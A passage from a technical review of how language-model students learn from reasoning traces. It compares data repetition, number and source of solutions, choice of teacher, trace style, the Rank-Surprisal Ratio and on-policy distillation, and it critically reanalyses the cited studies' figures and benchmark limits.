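A developer who wants a larger dataset can collect new questions or more answers to the old ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared the two by building seven datasets of increasing size. The smallest had 36,000 examples and the largest 2.2 million, drawn from 383,000 mathematics and programming questions. DeepSeek-R1 generated all the answers, and the student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained with extra mathematics.

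The first four datasets had one answer per question and differed in the number of questions. The next ones had more questions and more answers per question. Between the sixth and the seventh, the number of questions stayed about the same while the answers per question nearly doubled, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. Extra answers can therefore help a lot even when a dataset already has several per question.

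To compare the two kinds of growth, Liu and colleagues fitted the equation

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

where $z$ is the average score on two editions of AIME and two of LiveCodeBench, $x$ is the number of questions and $y$ is the number of answers per question. They rescaled both logarithms to have the same spread, and found $a = 4.8$ and $b = 2.6$. They concluded that new questions probably help more, and that extra answers are a practical alternative once new questions become hard to find.

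The coefficients exaggerate the difference because, after the rescaling, each one gives the effect of a typical change across these seven datasets, not the effect of doubling. The typical change was larger for questions, whose number grew more than tenfold, than for answers per question, which grew less than sixfold. A rough adjustment for this reduces the advantage of new questions from about 1.8 times to 1.4 times. Seven points are also very few for fitting an equation with three unknown numbers, especially as questions and answers mostly grew together.

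All four tests were in the subjects the students trained on, so the result is little evidence about transfer. Later training can also shrink such differences. The gap on AIME 2024 between students trained on the fifth and seventh datasets fell from 6.6 points to 1.6 after both went through RL.

### Reading the same traces again

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) held the number of training updates fixed and varied how often the student saw each trace. The traces covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. Each update used a single trace, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass over 51,200 traces or 16 passes over 3,200.

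Training for 16 passes over the small set led to much higher AIME 2024 scores than one pass over the large set. Olmo3-7B, a pretrained model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 42.3% after the 16 passes and 17.7% after the single pass. Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% and 12.3%, respectively. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so poor tuning of the single-pass runs doesn't explain the gap.

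A breakdown of Olmo3-7B's responses to GPQA Diamond shows where much of the gain came from, in percent:

| Passes | Traces | Responses finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8 | 43.0 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6 | 40.6 | 40.0 |

After one pass, the student usually kept writing until it reached the 30,000-token limit. After 16 passes it nearly always finished, but its finished answers were no more accurate than those it finished after one pass. Repetition therefore seems mainly to have taught the student to stop. The repetition may also have improved its reasoning somewhat, because the few responses it finished after one pass were probably to easier questions.

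Too many passes can lower a model's score. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, Qwen3-4B scored 29.1% after 8 passes but 12.4% after 128 passes over 400 traces. Olmo3-7B stayed at about 38% after 128 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest tracking how often the student's most probable next token matches the training trace. Olmo3-7B's score levelled off once this match rate approached 100%, and Qwen3-4B's had begun to fall by then.

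Olmo3-7B lost less general knowledge when it memorised 200 traces over many passes than when it trained on new traces for the same number of updates. The measure was MMLU, a broad knowledge test that compares the probabilities of the answer options, so a student doesn't have to finish a long response to score well.

Ren and colleagues found the same advantage for repetition when they trained on mathematics alone. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base three schedules of 640 updates each, with these scores in percent:

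| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 70.5 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 73.6 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |

The first two schedules used the same amount of computation. Eight passes over an eighth of the questions raised the GPQA Diamond score by 13 points, so this schedule gave better transfer to science than one pass over all of them.

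The third schedule did best, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that more varied data still helps. But it also processed eight times as many examples as the others, in larger batches. Even with both advantages, its lead over the second schedule on GPQA Diamond was 3.4 points, less than the standard error of about 5 points for an unpaired comparison.

### A new solution at each visit

In these repetition experiments, the student was trained on the same trace each time. Hou and colleagues tested whether using a new solution each time works better, as part of a study comparing SFT with RL. They trained one student for one pass over eight solutions per question, and others for two passes over four solutions, four passes over two, or eight passes over one. Every student was trained on each question eight times, and only the number of distinct solutions differed.

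The students trained on fewer distinct solutions did worse on tests outside mathematics. This is the most direct evidence here that solution diversity helps transfer, though Hou and colleagues trained only one student in each setting.

This result is compatible with the finding that repetition helps. In the experiments by Kopiczko's and Ren's groups, extra passes replaced new questions that the student would have seen only once, whereas here they replaced new solutions to questions it would see eight times anyway. Seeing a question several times seems to help, and seeing a new solution each time seems to help more. Liu and colleagues' students also benefited from both, since they kept improving for about five passes even on the dataset with the most answers per question.

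Repeated solutions may also make what a student learns less durable. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trains three copies of a model for 140 updates on the model's own correct solutions. The first copy trains on 4,480 problems once each. The second trains on 579 problems about eight times each, with the same solution every time, and the third trains on those 579 problems with a new solution each time. All three then train on unrelated data, such as ordinary instructions. The paper concludes that repeated solutions leave a model's reasoning fragile under such later training. None of the solutions came from a teacher, so students trained by distillation could behave differently.

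Sampling a teacher repeatedly doesn't guarantee very different solutions. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares 16 traces per question from QwQ-32B with a set built to include several approaches to each question. On the Vendi Score, a measure of variety related to Jung and colleagues' G-Vendi, the teacher's traces scored 10.95 and the other set scored 13.81. After RL, the model trained on the more varied set solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts. The solutions in the two sets also came from different sources, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

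### Teacher traces and traces from the student's own RL model

Hou and colleagues' main experiment varied the number of solutions and their source. They started from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B and used 17,391 mathematics questions. They trained one copy of the model by RL, with eight attempts at each question, and other copies by SFT for one pass.

The SFT solutions came from two models: a larger teacher, Qwen3-14B, and the copy of the student that had already gone through RL. The researchers sampled each model up to 128 times per question and kept one correct solution, which gave about 15,000 examples from each model. They also mixed the two sets in various proportions.

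They tested every model on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve general tasks outside mathematics. The scores, in percent, were:

| Training | Mathematics | Twelve general tasks | MMLU-Pro | General tasks without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.7 | 33.8 | 9.2 | 37.5 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| SFT, teacher's solutions | 50.3 | 34.9 | 1.1 | 41.7 |
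| SFT, RL model's solutions | 51.3 | 38.7 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL model and 30% teacher | 51.9 | 40.1 | 21.3 | 44.5 |

(The last column and the SFT averages for mathematics are calculated from the paper's individual scores.)

All the trained models did about equally well on mathematics. On the general tasks, SFT on the teacher's solutions barely improved on the starting model, and the best mixture was still almost 4 points behind RL.

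Most of that gap comes from MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. Their questions have about ten options, so guessing would score around 10%, but the student trained on the teacher's solutions scored 1.1% and 0.8%. The scoring program almost certainly could not find an answer in most of the student's responses. The student may have run out of tokens or given its answer in a form the program didn't recognise, such as the box requested in mathematics prompts. Hou and colleagues don't explain these scores. In their appendix, they say only that they used the testing software's default chat template.

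Without those two tests, the gap between RL and SFT on the teacher's solutions shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and the best mixture matches RL. Almost all of the gains over the starting model come from ACPBench, which tests planning, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks. The starting model scored only 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so better formatting may account for some of that improvement too.

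The comparison may also understate how well the teacher's traces work. Ren and colleagues found that students need several passes over a teacher's long traces before their scores outside mathematics recover, and the students in this comparison made only one. The RL model's solutions were probably easier to learn from because they were closer to what the students would have written themselves.

### From 15,000 solutions to 138,000

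SFT had used one solution per question and RL eight attempts, so Hou and colleagues then made the amounts more equal. They built three further datasets from each model's solutions:

- about 10,000 examples, one for each question that the model had solved at least once during RL;
- about 39,600 examples, with as many correct solutions to each question as the model had found during RL;
- about 138,000 examples, made up of those 39,600 plus 98,600 solutions with wrong answers, to match the total number of RL attempts.

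The set of 10,000 did better on the general tasks than the original 15,000. Hou and colleagues suggest that training on questions the student could not solve during RL may hurt transfer. Increasing the number of correct solutions to 39,600 improved results greatly, and adding the wrong solutions improved them further.

SFT on 138,000 of the RL model's solutions averaged 43.7% on the general tasks, almost the same as RL at 43.8%. Replacing 10% of these solutions with the teacher's raised the average to 44.4%. The standard errors are about 0.4 points and don't include variation between training runs, so the 0.6-point lead over RL may be due to chance.

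The extra solutions helped much less when the teacher wrote them. Students trained only on the teacher's solutions improved from 34.9% with 15,600 examples to 36.7% with 138,000, while those trained on the RL model's solutions improved from 38.7% to 43.7%. SFT therefore matched RL only when students were trained on the RL model's solutions, and a developer who has such a model may not need the SFT student.

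The teacher's solutions were at less of a disadvantage with a different student, Qwen3-8B-Base. With the same number of examples, RL averaged 42.5%, SFT on the teacher's solutions 39.7%, and an equal mixture of the two sources 42.6%. The best share of teacher solutions was 50% for this student and 10% for the earlier one, and it had been 30% with the smaller dataset. Each mixture was run only once, so these figures don't establish a best proportion.

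Solutions with wrong answers helped, even though they made up 71% of the largest dataset. Many of them contain mostly sound reasoning. Qwen3-32B judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample, and a second model did so in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4%, but nearly 90,000 wrong ones remained. Kopiczko and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training students on only correct or only incorrect traces, and those trained on incorrect traces did about as well.

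### Counting solution methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more rare methods. They count 138 methods, based on labels from Qwen3-32B. Some are specific techniques, such as parity arguments, generating functions and Vieta's formulas, but others are very broad, including "arithmetic operations", "geometry (general)" and "other", so 138 is not a count of distinct ways to solve a problem.

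They count a dataset as covering a method if the method appears in it at least 100 times. The RL model's solutions covered 101 methods with one solution per question and 132 with eight. Some of that increase comes simply from having more solutions. A method that appears 20 times with one solution per question would appear about 160 times with eight, and so pass the threshold, even if the solutions were no more varied.

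To test whether rare methods matter, the researchers trained a student only on solutions that used the more common methods, and compared it with one trained on the full range. They then counted how often each student used rare methods on the two MMLU-Pro tests:

| Test | Student | Uses of rare methods | Uses in correct responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Common methods only | 455 | 40 | 9% |
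| MMLU-Pro | Full range | 550 | 108 | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro+ | Common methods only | 431 | 21 | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro+ | Full range | 589 | 84 | 14% |

The student trained on the full range of methods used rare methods somewhat more often, and far more of those responses were correct. This is better evidence than the coverage counts, because the researchers removed the rare methods deliberately. But it comes from the two tests on which answer format seems to matter most. If the student trained on common methods gave fewer answers that the program could read, a smaller share of its responses would be marked correct, whatever method it used. Comparing the students' accuracy on responses without rare methods would help to show whether this happened.

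### A theorem about rare methods

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about why SFT might neglect rare methods while RL does not. In their simplified setting, each question has $K$ solution methods, and its text contains a cue for each one. The model is a single attention layer, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each word gets. It already maps each cue to the right answer, so it only has to learn to attend to the cues and ignore the other words.

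The SFT data uses method $k$ with probability $p_k$. One method is common and the rest are rare. RL instead rewards the model for the total probability it gives to all the correct answers. After one update, the test presents questions that contain the cue for only one method, so the model can't fall back on the common one. If $E$ is the probability that it gives the right answer, the theorem states that, for large $K$:

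- after RL, $1 - E = O(K^{-3})$ for every method, which means that the chance of error shrinks at least as fast as $1/K^3$, up to a constant;
- after SFT, the same holds for methods with $p_k \ge 1/\log K$;
- after SFT, $E \le 1/2$ for methods with $p_k \le 1/K$.

The rate in the first two statements seems too optimistic. The proof leaves out the probability the model assigns to the question's other $K - 1$ answers, and including it makes the error about $1/K$. This error still goes to zero as $K$ grows, so the contrast between common and rare methods holds.

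If $K$ is 138, for example, the theorem guarantees success for a method that appears in about 20% or more of solutions, and predicts failure for one that appears in less than 0.7%. It doesn't cover methods in between. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most four of the 138 methods could reach the upper threshold.

The theorem also doesn't explain why a larger dataset would help. The thresholds apply to a method's share of the solutions, and sampling more solutions from the same model leaves the expected share unchanged. A larger sample is less likely to miss a rare method, but the theorem assumes that SFT learns from the exact probabilities, so sample size doesn't affect its result. Raising the share of rare methods would require choosing solutions for variety or asking the teacher for different approaches.

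RL's advantage follows largely from the assumptions. The model starts by giving equal attention to every cue, and the update uses the exact expected reward over all $K$ methods. In practice, RL learns only from the attempts a model happens to make, so it can't reinforce a method the model never tries. The setting also leaves out multi-step reasoning and doesn't require the model to learn the methods themselves.

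## Experiments that change the teacher or the form of the traces

Hou and colleagues' student models learned more from RL-trained copies of themselves than from a larger teacher, so the benefit of a trace depends partly on which model wrote it. Several groups have also found that weaker models can be better teachers than the highest-scoring ones.

### Stronger models that teach less well

Guha and colleagues compared three teachers for the last step of their recipe, keeping the same student and dataset size as in their other experiments. The students' average scores, in percent, were:

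| Training questions | Teacher | All eight | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Programming | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Programming | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Mathematics | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 |

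QwQ-32B beat R1 as a teacher by 1.9 points when the training questions were on programming and by 2.6 points when they were on mathematics. Yet R1 itself scores higher than QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, 9 on CodeElo and 23 on JEEBench. If separate runs vary by about a point, the 1.9-point lead could be chance. The lead of almost 7 points on mathematics tests after mathematics training is less likely to be chance, but those tests contain new problems of a kind already seen in training.

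Neither teacher consistently produced the better student on subjects missing from the training data. After mathematics training, QwQ's student did better than the other teacher's student on science but worse on programming. After programming training, QwQ's student did better on mathematics but slightly worse on science.

Phi's students almost completely failed the programming tests, perhaps because they copied Phi's omission of code markers.

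Claude 3.7 was also a disappointing teacher. Guha and colleagues replaced the traces in the *s1* dataset, whose questions are mostly mathematical, with traces from either R1 or Claude. The student trained on R1's traces scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, and the one trained on Claude's scored 51.5%, although Claude itself reaches about 76%. This mostly tests transfer to another subject. The 12-point gap between the students is more than twice its standard error of about 5 points.

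Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, ran a much larger comparison, with 11 teachers and five pretrained students. Every teacher answered the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times, and each student trained separately on each resulting dataset. The rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' scores averaged only 0.23, and a teacher's size was almost uncorrelated with its students' scores (0.01).

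A Qwen3 teacher with 4 billion parameters produced better students than one with 235 billion in all five cases, by 5 to 9 points. QwQ-32B was among the best teachers for every student, including a Llama model, so its success in the OpenThoughts experiments probably wasn't just because the student there was also a Qwen model. All these scores come from competition mathematics, so they measure performance on new problems but not transfer to other subjects.

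### Traces that lowered a capable student's scores

The students in these comparisons had little or no earlier training in long reasoning. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already reason at length. They took 50,000 AoPS contest problems for which they had traces from both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1. They matched the number of traces per problem, which gave 264,000 examples from each teacher, and made a third set of the same size with half from each. The table gives pass@1 in percent, without tools:

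| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.04 | 77.08 | 63.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 71.04 | 59.38 | 49.30 |
| Half from each | 76.46 | 66.25 | 55.71 |
| None (starting model) | 81.25 | 71.67 | 57.33 |

The student learned far more from gpt-oss-120b. The strongest evidence is the 14-point gap on HMMT, which has 196 problems here, so the standard error of a difference is only 3 or 4 points.

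R1's traces seem to have made the student worse, as its score on AIME 2025 fell by 12 points. Part of that drop may come from the test settings, because Du and colleagues tested the trained students at a temperature of 1.0 and the starting model at its default of 0.6. A higher temperature produces more unlikely tokens, and a single bad one can spoil a long solution. However, the student trained on gpt-oss's traces also ran at 1.0 and still beat the starting model on two of the three contests.

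SFT can harm a capable student, because it pushes the student away from its own way of reasoning even if the new traces are worse. Testing all four models at both temperatures would show how much of the loss is real. The experiment again used new contest problems, so it doesn't show whether the student's reasoning in other subjects also got worse.

### Mixing teachers

Using two teachers makes the solutions more diverse, but in Du and colleagues' experiment it did not beat using the better teacher alone. On all three contests, the student trained on both teachers' traces scored within 2 points of the midpoint between the scores of the two students trained on one teacher each. One would expect this result if each half of the data contributed separately and the variety added nothing.

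Yang and colleagues' results show the same pattern with 11 teachers. As a baseline, they chose one trace at random for each problem from all the teachers' attempts. The scores of students trained on this mixture can be compared with the average over students trained on one teacher each:

| Student | Average over single teachers | Random mixture | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71.5 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
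| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0 | 22.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.6 | 45.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.3 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8 | 27.9 | 34.2 |

The mixture was slightly worse than the average for every student and 6 to 8 points worse than the best teacher. Both experiments tested only mathematics. Hou and colleagues found mixtures that beat either source alone on general tasks, but one of their two sources was an RL-trained copy of the student.

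Several teachers can also build a single trace together, step by step, as in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026). Its traces reached the right answer more often than those from the other methods it compares, especially when the teachers were different models. But more accurate traces don't necessarily produce better students. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the share of correct answers in a teacher's traces had a correlation of only 0.33 with its students' scores.

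### Branching and direct reasoning

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NaturalThoughts, tried to explain in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* why students learn more from gpt-oss-120b's traces than from R1-0528's. They had both models answer about 500,000 mathematics problems, kept only traces with correct answers, and trained four pretrained students on each model's traces. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the three Qwen students scored about 5 points higher when trained on the gpt-oss traces, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 points higher.

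R1's traces were much easier for the students to predict. The students' average training loss per token fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on R1's traces but only to about 0.6 on those from gpt-oss. A loss of 0.25 corresponds to a typical probability of 78% for the teacher's next token, and a loss of 0.6 to 55%. Li and colleagues found that R1's traces contain more routine text, such as simple sums, which lowers the average. On the words that direct the reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "thus", the losses were closer (about 1.5 and 1.8). A student can therefore reach a low training loss because the dataset has a lot of easy text, without having learned to reason well.

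To compare the reasoning itself, they split 100 traces from each teacher into steps, and another language model labelled each step:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Steps that propose a new idea or path | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Steps that continue the current line of deduction | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Chance that one proposal directly follows another | 53% | 34% |

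R1 more often moved from one idea to the next without working them out. On the problem about fractions and 20!, it might suggest listing the divisors, then trying a smaller factorial, then looking for symmetry, before pursuing any of them. A Qwen3-8B student trained on R1's traces showed the same tendency on AIME problems.

Deduction makes up a smaller percentage of the steps in R1's traces, but the traces contain about twice as many deductive steps, roughly 160 per trace compared with 84, along with more exploration. These counts depend on punctuation, because the researchers split the text at line breaks, full stops and question marks.

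Two interventions give better evidence than the counts. In one, Li and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the students. Performance fell more with gpt-oss traces than with R1 traces, which suggests that R1's contained more steps the students didn't need.

In the other, they removed the R1 traces that branched most, measured by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the least branching half raised its AIME 2025 score from 54.0% to 59.1%. Its average over all five benchmarks rose from 57.4% to 59.6%, whereas training on the most branching half lowered it to 56.2%. Both halves were the same size and the number of training steps was fixed, so neither dataset size nor repetition can explain the difference between them.

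Branching still explains only part of the gap between this student and the one trained on gpt-oss traces, because the 2.2-point average gain closes about 40% of it. Each problem had one trace, so removing a trace also removed its problem from the training data, and some kinds of problems may lead to more branching. A second filter partly addresses this by comparing the number of steps the two teachers took on the same problem. Removing the 10% of R1 traces with the largest relative excess of steps over gpt-oss raised Qwen3-8B's average by 1.5 points.

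Removing the longest 20% of traces had the opposite effect, lowering Qwen3-8B's score by 2.9 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B's by 5.1. Long traces were useful even though heavily branching ones were not. Li and colleagues use "generalization" for all these results, but every test was mathematical, so the results concern new problems in the same subject.

### When R1 is the better teacher

Yang and colleagues included the same two teachers and got the opposite result. R1-0528 beat gpt-oss-120b for all five students. Two of those students also appear in Li and colleagues' study. Their average scores, in percent, were:

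| Student | Study | Problems | R1-0528 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Li and colleagues | About 500,000 | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | 47.3 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Li and colleagues | About 500,000 | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | 28.1 | 15.2 |

(The studies average over different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.)

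The amount of data may explain the reversal. The gpt-oss style is further from what these students would write, so they may need many examples to learn it before they benefit from its directness. R1's style is more familiar, so a few thousand traces may be enough. Du and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since they used 264,000 traces and those from gpt-oss worked better. Llama also improved when Yang and colleagues combined 11 teachers' traces for the same problems, scoring 41.5% with 55,000 traces compared with 28.2% with the best single teacher's 5,000.

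The studies also differ in that Li and colleagues discarded wrong answers, while Yang and colleagues kept them and trained for eight or ten passes. Training the same student model on each teacher's traces for 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 problems, with everything else fixed, would show whether the better teacher changes with the amount of data. Until that is tested, a teacher ranking from a small pilot run may be a poor guide for a large dataset.

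### Removing self-reflection

Guha and colleagues removed self-reflection from 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, identifying it by phrases such as "wait" and "but wait". They reported a 49% relative drop in average performance. The procedure also cut the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 300, so the student lost 97% of the text along with the reflection.

A second test helps to separate the two. Here they kept reflection but removed every trace above a length limit:

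| Training traces | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,593 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 51.4 |
| Without self-reflection | 328 | 5.0 | 61.8 | 31.5 | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| At most 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 16.7 | 70.2 | 32.3 | 26.9 | 34.2 |
| At most 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 22.0 | 79.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 42.3 |

(The reported averages don't match the four scores shown, so they probably include other benchmarks.)

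Training on short traces that still contained reflection produced about two thirds of the loss. Length may not explain all of that, because the length limit also reduced the number of examples and probably favoured easier problems. The remaining third could come from the missing reflection or from even shorter traces. A cleaner test would replace the reflective passages with the same amount of direct working on the same problems.

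Ren and colleagues' comparison with and without thinking has the same confound, because removing the thinking also removed most of the text. Neither experiment contradicts Li and colleagues, who removed the traces that branched most and left the others whole. The OpenThoughts data includes science and programming as well as mathematics, so all of these tests were in subjects covered in training.

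### Traces with wrong answers

Guha and colleagues found that filtering for correct answers did not raise the average score. To compare answer filters on equal amounts of data, they generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the remaining answers. Random selection gave an average of 41.6% over their eight benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for answers verified by a GPT model. The verified set did slightly better on the science tests (48.3% compared with 46.7%), which covered a different subject from the training questions.

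For an earlier version of their dataset, the effect of verifying traces depended on the student. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 45.0% when trained on unverified traces and 41.9% when trained on verified ones. For a 32-billion-parameter student, verification raised the average from 62.1% to 64.5%. This might mean larger students benefit more from correct data, but two pairs of models are not enough to establish that.

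Hou's and Kopiczko's groups also found that incorrect traces can help. This may be because teachers make more mistakes on hard problems, so filtering out incorrect traces removes some of the problems that give a student the most practice. Chandra and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shape of Thought* that the distribution of the training text, meaning how it is written, can matter more than its correctness.

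Capable reasoning models wrote the OpenThoughts traces, so the results don't show that a mostly wrong teacher would work. In Yang and colleagues' similar collection, the teachers were right on about 78% to 86% of the problems. All of Li and colleagues' traces had correct answers, so correctness can't explain the gap they found between teachers.

### Matching traces to the student

If the best teacher depends on the student, developers need a way to choose one before paying for a full training run. Yang and colleagues propose a score that looks for traces the student finds surprising but not alien:

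$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(r_t, 100)}{\sum_t -\log p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the untrained student gives to the trace's token $t$, and $r_t$ is that token's rank among all possible next tokens, with 1 the most probable. A lower Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR) is better. For a single token, the ratio works like this:

| Token in the trace | Probability | Rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
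| What the student would write anyway | 0.9 | 1 | 9.5 |
| A plausible alternative | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Something the student would hardly consider | 0.001 | 50 | 7.2 |

The score favours the plausible alternative because the student has little to learn from the predictable token and may find the improbable one too unfamiliar to learn from. Across the 11 teachers, RSR had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' mathematics scores, compared with 0.49 for surprise alone. Lowering the cap on ranks from 100 to 50 reduced RSR's correlation to 0.70.

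Yang and colleagues then used RSR to pick one of 33 traces for each problem. The students averaged 51.3% in mathematics, compared with 44.0% when traces were picked at random. Also requiring the traces to have correct answers lowered the average slightly, to 50.7%. Depending on the student, nearly half or more than half of the selected traces came from QwQ-32B.

They also tested these students on GPQA Diamond after training them only on mathematics. The five students averaged 40.4% with RSR and 35.3% with random selection. This is some evidence that well-matched traces also transfer better to another subject, but it isn't strong, because the five students took the same 198 questions and their gains ranged from 2 to 9 points.

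RSR's choices also complicate earlier findings that small models learn poorly from long traces. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that small students learn better from short solutions, and another which found that even a little long data can sharply lower their performance. But the traces RSR chose for Qwen2.5-3B averaged about 10,200 tokens, longer than those it chose for the 14-billion-parameter student. Qwen2.5-3B scored 34.8% on the mathematics tests after training on them, compared with 24.4% after training on the typically concise traces from gpt-oss-20b.

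Too little training may explain some of the poor results with long traces, since Yang and colleagues gave their small student ten passes through the data. The student's size still matters, because Ren and colleagues' smallest student did badly even after eight passes. Some developers interpolate between teachers with different styles. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* reports that students typically do best when the interpolated teacher is at an intermediate setting.

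### On-policy distillation

Better traces don't change the fact that SFT trains the student only on the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* calculates the score for each token as

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token the student wrote, and $y_{<t}$ is everything it wrote before that. The two terms are the log-probabilities that teacher and student give to the token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.9, the score is +0.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it only 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes it less likely.

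The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, and on every token, whereas RL typically gives one reward for the whole response. The method needs more access to the teacher than SFT does. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out that proprietary models often don't reveal their token probabilities, and that different model families divide text into different tokens.

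Nvidia avoided both problems by using earlier versions of the student as teachers. In a test with only mathematics questions, on-policy distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while RL reached 91.0% after 25. The 1-point difference is less than a third of one AIME question, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

The mathematics teacher was an earlier version of the student, taken after SFT and before RL on other tasks, so the gain on AIME probably came more from recovering lost skill than from learning from a stronger model. On ArenaHard, a test of responses to users' requests, 52 steps raised the score on difficult prompts from 71.5% to 85.5%, compared with 80.7% after 160 steps of RL from human feedback. Nvidia had trained on similar kinds of tasks in both cases, so neither result tests transfer to a new subject.

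Huan and colleagues attribute RL's better transfer to models learning best from their own text. If they are right, on-policy distillation should also transfer better than SFT on a teacher's traces. Testing this would require using the same teacher and mathematics questions for both methods, then testing the resulting models in other subjects.

The teacher's style can still matter when the teacher supplies token-level feedback. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), which adds a teacher's token preferences to RL, compares two Qwen3-8B teachers with almost identical accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%), one of which had extra training to keep its answers short. The concise teacher's student averaged 56.88%, while the other student averaged 58.96%. This may be because the concise teacher discouraged intermediate steps that its student still needed.

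## What a few benchmarks can and cannot measure

Most of the comparisons of teachers, question sources and numbers of solutions use about a dozen tests. A student model that outscores another on these tests may reason better, but the gap can also come from how researchers chose the recipe, chance, the scoring program, or test questions in the training data. Some of these effects are as large as the differences the studies report.

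### Next year's contest

Of the 12 benchmarks that Guha and colleagues used, five are contest mathematics and four are contest programming. These nine include three of the four withheld tests, so even a good score on the withheld tests mostly predicts good scores on future contests.

A student model can improve on unseen questions of a familiar type without improving elsewhere. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves. They rewrote the problems in one half, had Claude Opus 4.5 write worked solutions, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. Olmo 3's accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to about 86%, as much as on the half that had been rewritten for training. Its accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed between 28% and 30%.

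TrueDetective is a weak control, because guessing would score about 24% and the test may be too hard for this model. A similar experiment with programming problems did raise the score on a related test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Still, the MuSR result shows that a 20-point gain on unseen questions can come from practice with one kind of problem.

Reusing tests also makes studies less independent than they look. Ten studies that use AIME 2024 share the same 30 problems. If those problems happen to suit students trained on long traces, all ten will overstate the benefit.

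### Picking the best of many recipes

The OpenThoughts project chose the winner of each step mainly by its average score on eight benchmarks, and a winner chosen this way tends to be partly lucky. If $k$ recipes are equally good and their scores vary by chance with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score will exceed the true value by about

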